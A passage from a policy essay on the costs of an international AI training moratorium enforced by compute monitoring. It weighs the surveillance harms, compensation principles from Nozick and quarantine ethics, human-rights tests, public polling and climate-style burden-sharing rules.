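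Some of this fear seems justified. *Racial Profiling Among Scientists of Chinese Descent* (2021), by the Committee of 100, an organisation of prominent Chinese Americans, cites the group's own study of 15 years of economic espionage cases. The study found that people of Asian heritage were twice as likely as others to be falsely accused, and received punishments twice as severe. Suspicion has also outlasted the China Initiative. SCCEI's *The China Penalty Is Quietly Reshaping American Science* describes a survey of 1,249 American policymakers and foreign-policy experts, in which 28% gave unconditional support to a research project with Chinese partners, while 68% supported a matching project with German ones.

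AI monitoring could repeat this pattern, since many leading AI researchers in the United States were born in China. A treaty with China might reduce suspicion of these researchers by making the two countries partners, but it might also increase it, because each government would look for signs that the other was hiding research, and a scientist with colleagues in both countries would be an obvious person to question.

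### How people change what they read and write

In June 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting phone and internet data on a huge scale. Because the news came suddenly, researchers could compare people's behaviour before and after it. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) tracked monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, over 32 months. Views fell by 20–30% after the revelations, depending on the measure, and their earlier upward trend reversed. Penney didn't find the same change in a comparison group of popular articles.

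Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google searches in 11 countries for 282 terms, which people had rated by how likely each was to get them into trouble. Searches for the riskier terms fell by a few per cent after Edward Snowden's revelations about US government surveillance in June 2013. The writers' organisation PEN surveyed about 520 American writers later that year, and 16% said they had avoided writing or speaking about a subject because of surveillance. PEN campaigns for free expression, so its members were probably more worried about surveillance than most people.

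Reading about terrorism on Wikipedia is legal, and most people who do it are students or curious. The two studies of online behaviour can't show who stopped reading, or whether those people found the information elsewhere. But together with the evidence on scientists, the studies make it likely that many people change lawful behaviour when they think a government might be watching. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. If they believed inspectors could read those conversations, some would stop asking, even if the inspectors looked only for signs of AI research.

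### Would these powers help authoritarian governments?

Scher and colleagues respond to the fear of authoritarian abuse by pointing out that, without a treaty, a handful of people might control superintelligence. If there is a 30% chance that someone builds a superintelligence they can control, and a 20% chance that they then use it to rule permanently, the risk of permanent tyranny is 6%. A treaty is better for freedom if it brings the total risk below 6%.

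This argument is a good reply to anyone who would prefer no halt. It is a weaker defence of each power the treaty grants, because a halt with less surveillance might prevent the same concentration of power. It also applies only if someone can control superintelligence. Scher and colleagues expect that nobody could, which would make extinction a more likely alternative to the treaty than tyranny. And the treaty only postpones the problem unless governments use the time to decide who should control superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that leaders could make settling that question a condition for ending the halt.

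The same powers would also be more dangerous in some countries than in others. Risse argues that strong regulation without a commitment to human rights leads to repression. China already has extensive surveillance, so the treaty might add little to its government's powers, but it could make that surveillance look more legitimate. Americans have stronger courts, but Risse points out that more than 140 countries have a comprehensive privacy law and the United States has no federal one. Without new rules, Americans might have little protection if someone used the data from their identity checks for another purpose.

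### What safeguards can and can't do

The simplest safeguard is to collect less. If inspectors only slow down the connections in a data centre, they collect no conversations that could leak. Where inspectors do need personal information, a law could forbid anyone to use it for immigration, tax or ordinary criminal cases. Clear rules about honest mistakes would also help, since many scientists avoided grants for fear of making an error on a form. *Pandora's Box* reports that after the NIH's director acknowledged in 2024 that Asian researchers might feel targeted, the head of the Asian American Scholar Forum said that written, specific policies help to reduce racial bias.

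Another safeguard is to divide control. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must agree before anyone can see the data, and each sees only what it needs. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would have to agree before inspectors could make a surprise visit to a suspected site. This would protect each government from the other, but not a citizen whom both governments wanted to watch.

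Expiry dates on surveillance laws force politicians to vote again, but they often vote to renew. Congress gave the main law behind the National Security Agency's internet surveillance an expiry date in 2008, then renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. But in 2015 it let the law behind the bulk collection of phone records lapse, and replaced it with a narrower one.

Expiry dates would have a bigger effect under the treaty because each member of its Executive Council has a veto. If monitoring expired unless the Council renewed it, either the United States or China could end it alone by vetoing renewal, whereas if it continued until the Council voted to stop, either could keep it going alone. One option would be to let the powers that intrude most on individuals expire, such as tracking where researchers work, while the limits on training stay in force.

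A government can also revive a programme after ending it. American lawmakers tried to bring back the China Initiative through the 2026 federal budget. Asian American Scholar Forum's *Community Victory* (2026) reports that Congress dropped the plan in January 2026, after more than 1,000 academics and 80 organisations objected. Public opposition is therefore a safeguard too, but only in countries where people can organise and object openly. Risse recalls that Beijing promised in 1997 that Hong Kong would keep its own freedoms for fifty years, then imposed a national security law in 2020 and arrested activists, lawmakers and journalists.

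Independent redress lets people challenge what officials do to them, but it works badly when the surveillance is secret. In 2013 the US Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit against the National Security Agency's programme because the people suing couldn't prove the agency had watched them. The treaty's articles on research let scientists ask for clearer definitions, but don't give them an independent tribunal. A panel that could see secret evidence, overrule inspectors and clear someone's name quickly might have spared Gang Chen some of the year he spent under indictment. It would do less for the thousands of scientists who changed their work without anyone accusing them.

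## When imposing these costs can be justified

These costs can still be worth imposing if the danger is great enough. How great it has to be depends on the standard used. An economist might add up everyone's gains and losses, while a human-rights lawyer would look for a milder measure first. The differences are clearest in a single case, so this section uses the example of a ten-year moratorium on training new frontier models, enforced through compute monitoring.

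All the numbers in this example are invented, except the value of a life. Suppose the moratorium costs the average American $1,500 a year in income, or $15,000 over a decade. Suppose also that one person in 50 has an illness for which AI would otherwise have found treatments in time to save one in 20 of these patients. The average person's chance of dying during the decade then rises by 0.1 percentage points. American agencies value a life at $10 million, so this added risk is equivalent to losing another $10,000. Finally, suppose the moratorium cuts the chance that AI kills everyone from 1% to 0.5%. By the same measure, that benefit is worth $50,000 to the average person.

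### Gains that could compensate the losers

The moratorium leaves Americans $25,000 better off on average, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. That average combines a $35,000 gain for each healthy person with a $465,000 loss for each patient, who gets the same protection from AI but loses a 5% chance of survival, worth $500,000.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a way to judge changes that help some people and hurt others. Under the Kaldor-Hicks test, a change is an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do so. The moratorium passes this test because there are 49 healthy people for every patient. If each of them paid about $9,500, the patient would get $465,000 and each healthy person would still be about $25,500 better off.

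The moratorium passes the test even if nobody compensates the patients, who then bear the loss. Defenders of the test argue that governments make thousands of decisions, so most people will win from some and lose from others. That is plausible for roads and building permits, but someone who dies in the third year of a moratorium can't benefit from later decisions. Compensating the 6.8 million American patients would cost about $3.2 trillion, or roughly a tenth of one year's GDP. The government would also have to pay them while they were alive, without knowing which of them AI would have saved.

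Another problem with applying the test across several countries is that it gives more weight to people who can pay more. An average American might pay $50,000 to reduce their risk of death by half a percentage point, while someone with a twenty-fifth of that income might pay $2,000 for the same reduction. American agencies avoid this problem within the United States by using the same value for every life. A worldwide sum based on willingness to pay would mostly reflect what people in rich countries want.

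### Complaints from individuals

Contractualists don't let small gains to many people outweigh a large loss to one. In the version the philosopher T. M. Scanlon published in 1998, a policy is wrong if somebody has a stronger complaint against it than anyone has against some alternative. Here the alternative is to carry on without a moratorium.

Contractualists disagree about how to measure a person's complaint when a harm is only possible. Ex ante contractualists scale the complaint to the probability of the harm, so a 5% chance of death gives someone a twentieth of the complaint that certain death would. Ex post contractualists base it on the harm that people end up suffering.

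Suppose first that nobody knows who will fall ill. Everyone faces 0.1 points more risk from missing medicine and 0.5 points less risk from AI. If we judge by each person's prospects, everyone gains, so nobody has a complaint.

Now suppose the patients already have their diagnoses. The moratorium raises their chance of dying by 5 percentage points because of the missing treatments and lowers it by 0.5 points because AI is safer, a net rise of 4.5 points. Without the moratorium, a healthy person would face 0.5 points more risk. Leaving money aside, the patient's complaint is nine times as strong, so the moratorium is wrong on the ex ante view. Yet it causes the same deaths as before. If these figures held worldwide, about 8 million people would die for lack of treatment, while the lower risk from AI would save 41 million on average. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen objects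 to the ex ante view partly because it gives moral weight to irrelevant information about who is who.

Judging by outcomes avoids that, because the same number of patients die whoever they turn out to be. But their deaths are nearly certain, while AI would have had only a 1% chance of killing anyone. If unlikely outcomes count for less, the patients have the stronger complaint even when nobody has a diagnosis yet, and the moratorium is wrong even though everyone expected to gain from it. If unlikely outcomes count in full, people on both sides can complain of being killed or left to die, and contractualists who let numbers break a tie would choose the moratorium. Judging by outcomes also seems to forbid driving, because driving is certain to kill somebody and nobody's complaint about a slower journey is as strong as a complaint about being killed.

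Suikkanen's compromise considers both the harm people suffer and the risk they have to live under. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints by the objective risk instead of by what people know. That may not help much with AI, because if a system's design already settles whether it will turn on people, the objective risk is close to zero or close to 100%, and an estimate of 1% only reflects ignorance about which.

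The choice of view also affects what the losers can claim afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why society should compensate the victims of a risk it was right to allow. On that view, someone who was healthy when the moratorium began had no complaint then, so their family has no claim if they die because the moratorium delayed a treatment.

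### Nozick's principle and AI developers

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) deals with compensation more directly. Nozick was a libertarian who thought people have strong natural rights, so he had to explain how anyone may forbid an action that might turn out to be harmless. He uses the example of a person with epilepsy who wants to drive. This person might drive for a lifetime without hurting anybody, and a ban would leave them paying for taxis. Nozick argues that others may forbid the driving to protect themselves, but must compensate the person for the disadvantage the ban causes.

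Nozick argues that people may have a right to forbid something only on condition that they pay the person they restrict. This is a third option, besides forbidding it and owing nothing, or having no right to forbid it and leaving the driver alone.

Nozick doesn't think people who ban a risky activity must always compensate those they stop. They owe nothing to a neighbour who wants to play Russian roulette on them, or to a manufacturer who has to give up an efficient but very risky process. He first tried to explain this by how common an activity is, since almost everyone drives, while hardly anyone does those other things. But he saw that the manufacturer could describe the process as "earning a living", which is common too. So he based the principle on whether a ban leaves someone at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation. Losing your most profitable option isn't a disadvantage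 in this sense, though losing your only way to earn a living might be.

Most frontier developers wouldn't qualify for compensation under Nozick's principle. OpenAI could go on selling its existing models, and a researcher who took a large pay cut to work on drug discovery would still be much better off than most people. A lab also couldn't charge whatever the public would pay to be safe from it. Nozick compares charging people merely for not harming them to a protection racket. He would compensate people only for the disadvantage a ban causes them, even if that leaves them worse off than they were before it.

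A chip designer who could find no other work would have a better case for compensation. So would the owners of home computers, if monitoring ever reached them, because using a computer is a normal part of life. Patients would get no compensation, since the moratorium doesn't forbid them to do anything.

The principle gives less guidance on when a ban is allowed. Nozick doubts that believers in natural rights can find a principled line between acceptable and unacceptable risks. He also notes that many small risks can add up to a large one. If ten labs each create a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, the total is about 1%. Stopping all ten might be stricter than necessary, but if some were allowed to continue, someone would need the authority to decide which.

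Nozick expected that requiring compensation would prevent needless bans, because people who gained little from a ban wouldn't want to pay for it. That check would be weak here, since the public would owe the labs almost nothing. The principle is also one step in Nozick's longer argument that a minimal state can be legitimate. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that this argument fails at every step. Someone could accept Warren's criticism and still think it unfair to make the epileptic bear the cost of everyone else's safety.

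### Reciprocity, from the ethics of quarantine

People in quarantine are often healthy and stay at home to protect others. In 2002 the bioethicist Ross Upshur included reciprocity among four principles for such restrictions, meaning that society should help people with the burdens it asks them to bear for the public good. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, when thousands of people in Toronto went into quarantine, Ontario passed a law to protect their jobs.

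Reciprocity covers more people than Nozick's principle because it depends on why people bear the burden and doesn't require them to show that they are worse off than normal. The table applies both principles to the ten-year moratorium.

| Who loses | Under Nozick's principle | Under reciprocity |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholder in a frontier lab | Nothing | Little, since they took the risk for profit |
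| Frontier researcher who moves to drug discovery | Nothing | Help with the change of career |
| Student whose thesis topic becomes illegal | Something, if no comparable career is open | Time and money to start a new topic |
| University that must move 20 chips to a monitored site | Perhaps the extra expense | The cost of the move |
| Patient who misses a treatment | Nothing | Better care, and more medical research without frontier AI |

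Reciprocity also requires governments to make good use of the ten years. A quarantine ends when the danger of infection has passed, but a moratorium on AI doesn't make AI safer unless someone does the safety research. A government that stopped the labs and then spent almost nothing on that research would waste other people's sacrifice.

### The tests in human-rights law

Some restrictions are wrong even if the government pays for them. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, a government may limit free speech only through a clear and public law, for a legitimate purpose, and no further than necessary. Human-rights bodies apply much the same tests to privacy, asking whether the measure would work, whether a less restrictive one would work as well, and whether the harm is proportionate to the benefit. The United States has ratified the covenant.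 China has signed but not ratified it, so one of the two countries that would lead the inspections has no treaty duty to apply these tests.

A moratorium combines several restrictions, and some would be easier to justify than others. A register of clusters above 16 chips is a clear rule that barely affects private life. The research ban in the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues looks weak on legality, because officials could change the list of prohibited topics at any time, and people can't obey a rule they can't foresee. Publishing each change some months ahead would mostly fix that. Tracking where up to 70,000 researchers work would be justified only with evidence that checking the chips isn't enough. Reading people's chatbot conversations would fail the necessity test wherever slowing the connections between chips was enough.

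Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend similar limits on any control of compute. They would exclude small-scale computing, build privacy protection into the monitoring, review the controls periodically, and use them only for risks that justify acting in advance. The law usually lets people act and makes them pay for any damage afterwards. Extinction is a clear case for acting in advance, because no one would be left to claim compensation.

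Whether a milder measure is enough depends on the size of the danger. Suppose that outside evaluators and short waiting periods, roughly what Amodei proposes, would cost the average American $5,000 and remove 40% of the risk, while the moratorium would cost $25,000 and remove 50%. If the risk is 1%, the moratorium lowers it by a further 0.1 percentage points, worth $10,000, for an extra $20,000, which looks disproportionate. If the risk is 10%, the extra protection is worth $100,000 for the same $20,000. On a strict reading of "least restrictive", though, the moratorium passes in both cases, because a milder measure rules it out only if it protects people equally well.

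Governments may also suspend some rights during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. Those powers are meant to be temporary, and ten years would be a very long time to use them.

### How the verdict changes at 0.1%, 1% and 10%

Let p be the risk that AI kills everyone without a moratorium, and f the fraction of that risk which the moratorium removes for good. The average American's net gain is

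$10 million × p × f − $25,000

The moratorium breaks even when p × f is 0.25%. The table shows the net gain per person.

| Risk without a moratorium | Moratorium removes a tenth of it | Half | Nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −$24,000 | −$20,000 | −$16,000 |
| 1% | −$15,000 | +$25,000 | +$65,000 |
| 10% | +$75,000 | +$475,000 | +$875,000 |

A moratorium passes the cost-benefit test only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.25 percentage points. If the risk is 0.1%, even a moratorium that eliminated it would fail. If the risk is 1%, the moratorium must remove at least a quarter of it, and if the risk is 10%, at least a fortieth. Contractualists who judge by each person's prospects would require a much larger reduction. When it is known who is ill, a healthy person's complaint against continuing AI development is as strong as a patient's complaint against the moratorium only if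 the moratorium cuts the risk by 2.5 points, ten times the cost-benefit threshold.

Because p and f are multiplied together, doubling f, the share of the danger that a moratorium removes, has the same effect as doubling p, the danger itself. Public argument is mostly about p, but f may be harder to estimate. It depends on whether countries cheat, whether safety research makes progress, and what happens after the ten-year moratorium ends. A moratorium that only postponed the catastrophe would still give people ten more years, about a quarter of what the average person has left.

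A moratorium could also increase the risk from AI, for instance by leaving development to secret projects with poor safeguards. If it raised a 10% risk to 11%, it would cost each person $125,000 instead of $25,000. If it raised a 0.1% risk to 0.11%, the cost would be $26,000. So the people who are most worried about AI have the most reason to check that a moratorium would work. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump objects to slowing down because China would gain an advantage. This objection is serious if America stops alone but much weaker if China stops too.

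Some published estimates of what safety is worth leave out f. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that even at a risk of about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year, forever, to avoid extinction. That figure assumes the sacrifice removes the danger completely, which no moratorium can guarantee.

People who agree on p and f can still disagree about how much risk they would accept for a richer life. In slides by Jones (2025), the largest risk of extinction worth taking for faster growth ranges from 33% down to 2% or less, depending on how quickly extra income loses its value. If AI also halved death rates, even the more cautious people would accept a risk of about 25%.

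### Who may decide when experts disagree

Estimates of the risk vary widely, even among AI researchers. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that economists' models, including Jones's, assume a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people, without considering whether it would have an incentive to.

Averaging the estimates gives most of the influence to whoever is most worried. The average of 0.1%, 1% and 10% is 3.7%, and nine-tenths of that comes from the highest figure. If one adviser in 20 says 10% and the rest say zero, the average is 0.5%, and a moratorium that halved the danger would break even. If the government used the median instead, the estimate would be zero and the moratorium would not be justified. Neither method takes into account whether the worried adviser has better evidence than the rest.

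In 2008, an American court faced a version of this problem when opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked it to stop the project because they feared the collider could create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) tries to put a price on the loss they feared. Six billion lives at $5 million each come to $30 quadrillion, before counting anyone not yet born. On that basis, even a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is an expected loss of $30 billion, more than the collider cost to build. If judges accepted every such calculation, anyone who could describe a way for the world to end could halt almost any large experiment.

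Critics of a moratorium can fairly make the same complaint about AI. The most detailed plan, which comes from one non-profit whose staff think the danger is very high, would give two governments power over research everywhere. But insiders worry about AI too, whereas the worry about the collider came mostly from outsiders. Amodei, who runs one of the leading labs, shares the worry about AI but opposes a general pause, so people can share the activists' fears without supporting their remedy.

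The other reply is that developers already impose their own estimates on everyone else. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, point out that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk from superintelligence, and they conclude that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. More generally, they propose a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers would consider arranging payment for the risk itself, especially where the victims couldn't collect compensation after the harm. If a life is valued at $10 million, compensating every American for a 1% risk of death would take $34 trillion, which is about a year of American GDP and more than any AI company could pay.

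This reply shows that developers need a justification too, but not that a moratorium is justified. Bostrom and colleagues warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without also rewarding them for benefits they can't capture, could discourage useful work. The girl in Azerbaijan might one day need a medicine that the moratorium delayed, and nobody would have asked her about the delay either. Getting everyone's consent is impossible with or without a moratorium.

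Governments can make the decision easier to challenge and reverse. A legislature could publish the values of p and f it relied on, take evidence from people with no stake in the labs, and vote again every two years as the evidence changed. One advantage of a moratorium is that governments can lift it if it turns out to be a mistake, whereas extinction is irreversible. But lifting it wouldn't bring back the patients who had died, and a government that had come to like its new powers might not want to lift it.

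### What polls can show about consent

Most Americans want slower AI development. In a late September 2026 survey by the AP-NORC Center, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The margin of error for the full sample of 2,140 people was 2.9 percentage points, and the overall majority is well outside it. Among Republicans, 54% thought AI was developing too fast, but that majority is less certain because the margin of error is wider for a smaller group.

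But people can think AI is moving too fast without accepting a ten-year moratorium, and they can want a slower pace for reasons other than the risk of extinction. About 8 in 10 people in the same poll wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders report that about as many wanted it to give high priority to protecting workers.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a closer question with four options. 47% of people chose slowing down, and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. But *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters oppose companies building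 superintelligent AI at all. These answers are compatible, because someone can oppose superintelligence and still want better versions of today's models, though a ten-year moratorium would stop the development of both.

None of these questions specified what respondents would have to give up. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development, but people might answer differently if told that slower development would cost them $1,500 a year or delay a cancer treatment, or if given a figure for the risk.

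The polls are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to decide on the public's behalf. Labow reports that 39% trust neither party to do a good job on AI, and Quinnipiac University found that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When Fox News asked voters in late 2025 who should oversee AI, they split almost evenly among the industry, state governments and Congress.

A majority also can't consent for the patient who loses most. Americans are about 4% of the world's people, so even a clear American vote for a moratorium wouldn't show whether a data-centre technician in Johor or a nurse in Malawi had agreed to it.

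## Principles from climate policy for dividing the costs

Governments can't get everyone's consent to a moratorium, but they could divide its costs so that the people who did least to create the danger don't bear the largest share. Climate negotiators have argued about a similar problem since the early 1990s, and philosophers have proposed several principles for solving it.

Much of the writing that applies these principles to AI is about carbon emissions from the electricity AI uses. For example, in *Common but Different Futures*, Ray (2021) urges developing countries to help shape the rules on AI's climate costs before richer countries do it for them. Who should pay to reduce the risk from superintelligence is a separate question, because a data centre that runs entirely on solar power could still be used to train a dangerous model.

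### Causing the problem, gaining from it and being able to pay

In *Global environment and international inequality*, Shue applies to countries the rule parents teach children, that they should clean up their own mess. He argues that countries that have gained an unfair advantage by imposing costs on others without their consent should carry extra burdens that at least make up for that advantage. This is the polluter-pays principle, applied to the past as well as the future.

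The usual objection is that the people who built the first coal-burning factories knew nothing about global warming and are now dead. Shue replies that ignorance excuses people from punishment, such as paying double damages, but not from responsibility. Someone who breaks something by accident and expects others to clean it up is treating them as servants. Although the builders are dead, Shue argues, today's Belgians are still connected to the old factories, since a child born in Belgium in 1975 had far better prospects than one born in Bangladesh, largely because Belgium had industrialised.

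Philosophers disagree about whether countries should pay for emissions they made before they knew about the harm. Page (2008), in *Distributing the burdens of climate change*, contrasts Eric Neumayer, who would hold countries responsible whether or not they knew, with Simon Caney, who would count only emissions since 1990. Page also points out that India and Canada emitted about the same amount of carbon dioxide between 1850 and 2002. Under a pure polluter-pays rule, they would pay similar amounts, although Indians are much poorer.

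Partly for such reasons, *Cosmopolitan Justice, Responsibility, and Global Climate Change* (Caney 2005) calls the polluter-pays principle appealing but incomplete. In Page's summary of Caney's solution, people who exceed a safe quota of emissions should compensate their victims, and the world's rich should pay for any harm that can't be charged to anyone alive.

That second part relies on ability to pay, the principle that people with more should contribute more, whatever they did in the past. Shue imagines three people with incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, where the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each gives up a third, the richest still has $6,000, but the poorest has $600, which isn't enough.

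Critics of the ability-to-pay principle say that charging the rich more discourages people from producing wealth. Shue answers that people need some reward for producing more, but not an unlimited one. Page raises a harder problem. Under this principle, a rich country that industrialised cleanly would pay as much as an equally rich one that didn't. One reply is to give the clean country a discount, but that means taking past emissions into account after all. McLaughlin argues that ability to pay is a plausible principle in its own right and can also stand in for historical responsibility.

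Under the beneficiary-pays principle, people who gained from a harmful activity owe something even if they took no part in it. One objection is that nobody chooses to be born in an industrialised country, and it seems unfair to charge people for benefits they couldn't refuse. Page replies that people can't repay the ancestors who made them rich, but can pass on the favour by dealing with the harm that came with the wealth.

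Page would combine all three principles, using ability to pay to decide which countries contribute, past benefits to set each contributor's provisional share, and its record as a polluter to adjust that share.

### Sharing out a limited budget

If the world can safely emit only a limited amount, countries also have to divide up the right to emit. *Calculating countries' fair shares for addressing climate change* (Ives, 2025) criticises studies that confuse this question with who should pay.

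The simplest answer is an equal share for each person. Li, Pelz and colleagues, in *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions*, start from this idea and subtract what each country has already used:

remaining share = (country's population / world population) × total budget − past use

Counting from 1850, with a limit of 1.5°C of warming, they find that 86 countries, including the United States, Britain and Japan, had used up their shares by 2021. China had just run out, and India had 77% left.

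People don't all need to emit the same amount, however. A Canadian needs more heating than a Kenyan. Defenders of equal shares reply that people who need more could buy part of the shares of people who need less, so the Kenyan would at least be paid.

Another option, known as grandfathering, is to let everyone keep their existing share. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 partly did this by setting most targets as percentages of what a country had emitted in 1990. The obvious objection is that it rewards whoever polluted most, and Li and colleagues leave it out because they don't consider it a fair basis for sharing. Its defenders reply that people built homes and factories under the old rules. That is a good reason to give them time to adjust, but it hardly justifies letting them keep a larger share forever.

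The last principle is to protect subsistence before luxury. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain argued in 1991 that a poor family's "survival emissions" shouldn't count in the same way as a rich family's "luxury emissions". Shue applies a similar idea to costs, arguing that people who lack necessities shouldn't have to pay even for their own cooperation. Paying would mean diverting resources they need to survive to someone else's problem.

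Some people object that a country owes a decent minimum only to its own citizens. Shue answers that taking necessities from people harms them, and that the duty not to harm others applies across borders. A more practical difficulty is that rich people in poor countries can avoid contributing because their country's average income is low. Page notes that in 2008 there were 28 billionaires in China and 19 in India, yet Oxfam's proposed formula for climate funding would have required nothing from either country. The remedy is to count the incomes of individuals instead of national averages.

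### Common but differentiated responsibilities, from Rio to The Hague

In 1992 governments combined several of these ideas in the Rio Declaration, under the name "common but differentiated responsibilities". All countries must act, but some must do or pay more. The declaration said rich countries bear a special responsibility because of the pressure they put on the environment and the money and technology they have.

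The UN climate convention, which governments negotiated at the same time, added the words "and respective capabilities" and left out the first reason. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, explains that negotiators were more careful with the convention because it was legally binding. *Treaty Norms and Climate Change Mitigation* (2009) argues that the convention's norms still rule out three of five plausible ways to share the burden, and that the other two would both require very deep cuts by rich countries.

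The Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets for a fixed list of richer countries and none for the rest. The list soon looked out of date, because China, which was not on it, became the largest emitter in 2006. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and explains why it is fair, but nobody has the job of checking whether it is. Galvao Ferreira, in *Common but Differentiated Responsibilities and Respective Capabilities*, writes that countries broadly agree that rich ones should lead, but have never agreed on which criteria make a share fair or how much weight each should get.

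In a July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice found that countries should share the burden equitably, taking into account their past and present emissions and their current capabilities. For decades, rich countries had resisted any mention of historical responsibility. The court also said that a country's status as developed or developing can change, and that some countries now fall between the two.

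The opinion gives no formula, and the court said the principle creates no new obligations by itself, though it affects how to interpret existing ones. Rajamani, who was external counsel for Vanuatu in the case, thinks the opinion strengthens the law but will be hard to apply while countries set their own targets.

An AI treaty would need the same flexibility about which countries count as developed, and would need it sooner. The climate convention classed China as a developing country, and China is now one of the two leaders in AI. A fixed list of paying countries could be out of date within a few years.

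### What counts as contributing to the risk from AI

A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it comes from, but the risk from a given amount of compute depends on how it is used. A training run for a weather model adds much less risk than an equally large one for a general-purpose agent, and some compute goes to safety research, which should reduce the risk.

Even for carbon, the result depends on who counts as the polluter. Ives cites a finding that New Zealand's 2012 emissions differed by 27% depending on whether they included goods made there or consumed there. Neither method assigns oil exporters such as Saudi Arabia the emissions from the oil their customers burn. The same problem would arise if an American company trained a model in Malaysia, on chips made in Taiwan, and sold it mainly to Europeans.

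| What counts as contributing | Climate equivalent | Who is responsible for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting the training | Emissions inside a country's borders | Malaysia |
| Owning the model | Emissions by a country's companies | United States |
| Using the model | Emissions from making imported goods | Mainly European countries |
| Supplying the hardware | Oil and coal sold abroad | Taiwan, and others in the supply chain |

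Ownership seems the best of these measures because the owner decides what to train and how carefully, but it is still rough. Under this measure, Britain and Canada would be responsible for little of the risk, although much of the research behind modern AI was done in London and Toronto. A company could also move its headquarters to a country that has to pay less.

The Pew Center on Global Climate Change (1998) suggested looking at a country's opportunity to cut emissions, alongside its responsibility and standard of living. For AI, opportunity is a better guide to which countries should act than to which should pay. The Netherlands and Taiwan have an unusual opportunity because they could cut off most of the supply of new top-end chips, but doing so would cost them far more than their part in creating the risk could justify.

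The date from which to count past contributions, long disputed in climate policy, matters much less for AI. It matters a great deal to Britain whether its emissions count from 1850 or from 1990. But the compute used to train leading AI models grew about fourfold a year in the decade to 2024. If total training compute grows at that rate, 75% of all the training compute ever used was used in the past year, and 94% in the past two, so it makes almost no difference whether the count starts in 2012 or 2022.

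### Can developers plead ignorance?

Li and colleagues use 1990 as their alternative starting date because the UN's climate panel published its first report that year, and governments could hardly claim ignorance afterwards. Leading AI developers have a much weaker claim to ignorance than the early factory owners had. Scher and colleagues quote Sam Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He wrote that in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded.

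Some developers sincerely think the risk is negligible, so if liability depends on knowledge, the test would have to be what a reasonable developer could have foreseen. Their competitors' public warnings make it hard to argue that the risk was unforeseeable. But a rule based on knowledge would penalise companies that study the risk and admit to it, and reward those that avoid studying it. Charging developers regardless of what they knew, as Neumayer would, avoids this problem.

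A more common excuse is that someone else would have built the AI anyway. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his own part in the race this way. The claim may well be true, but a factory owner could say the same about pollution. If the excuse worked for one developer, it would work for all of them, and nobody would be responsible for a danger they created together.

Other people could plead ignorance more convincingly. A Dutch engineer who built chipmaking machines in 2015 was probably thinking about phones, and a teacher whose pension fund bought Nvidia shares may not have known. Given Shue's distinction between punishment and responsibility, it may be fair to ask them for part of what they gained, but not for more.

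### Who has gained, and who would gain from a halt

Most people who have gained from AI are still alive, which makes the beneficiary-pays principle easier to apply to AI than to climate change. Much of the gain has gone to shareholders, and the wealthiest tenth of American households own most of the shares. But a halt would wipe out some of those gains. Page points out that nobody has a duty to pass on benefits they never received, and the same should hold for benefits they have since lost. A levy on share gains should therefore apply only to the gains that remain after the halt.

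Users have gained too, but a nurse who asks a chatbot about drug interactions doesn't need superintelligence. It would be unfair to charge her for a danger that comes from trying to build something much more powerful than the chatbot she uses.

A halt would also create new gains for some countries. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, the United States and China could keep using models that nobody else would be allowed to match. Even someone who thought neither country had done anything wrong could ask them to pay for that advantage.

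### Where the comparison with climate fails

Every country emits greenhouse gases, but only a few companies train frontier models. This makes it easier to identify who is responsible for AI risk than for climate change, and governments could charge the companies directly. It also helps that frontier AI is recent, so most of the companies, owners and engineers involved are still around.

The comparison is also less useful because nobody has measured the risk from superintelligence, whereas scientists can measure how much the planet has warmed. A developer who thinks the risk is zero will say it has caused nothing equivalent to pollution and so owes nothing. Dividing costs by ability to pay avoids this objection, because that principle applies to any common project, regardless of who made it necessary.

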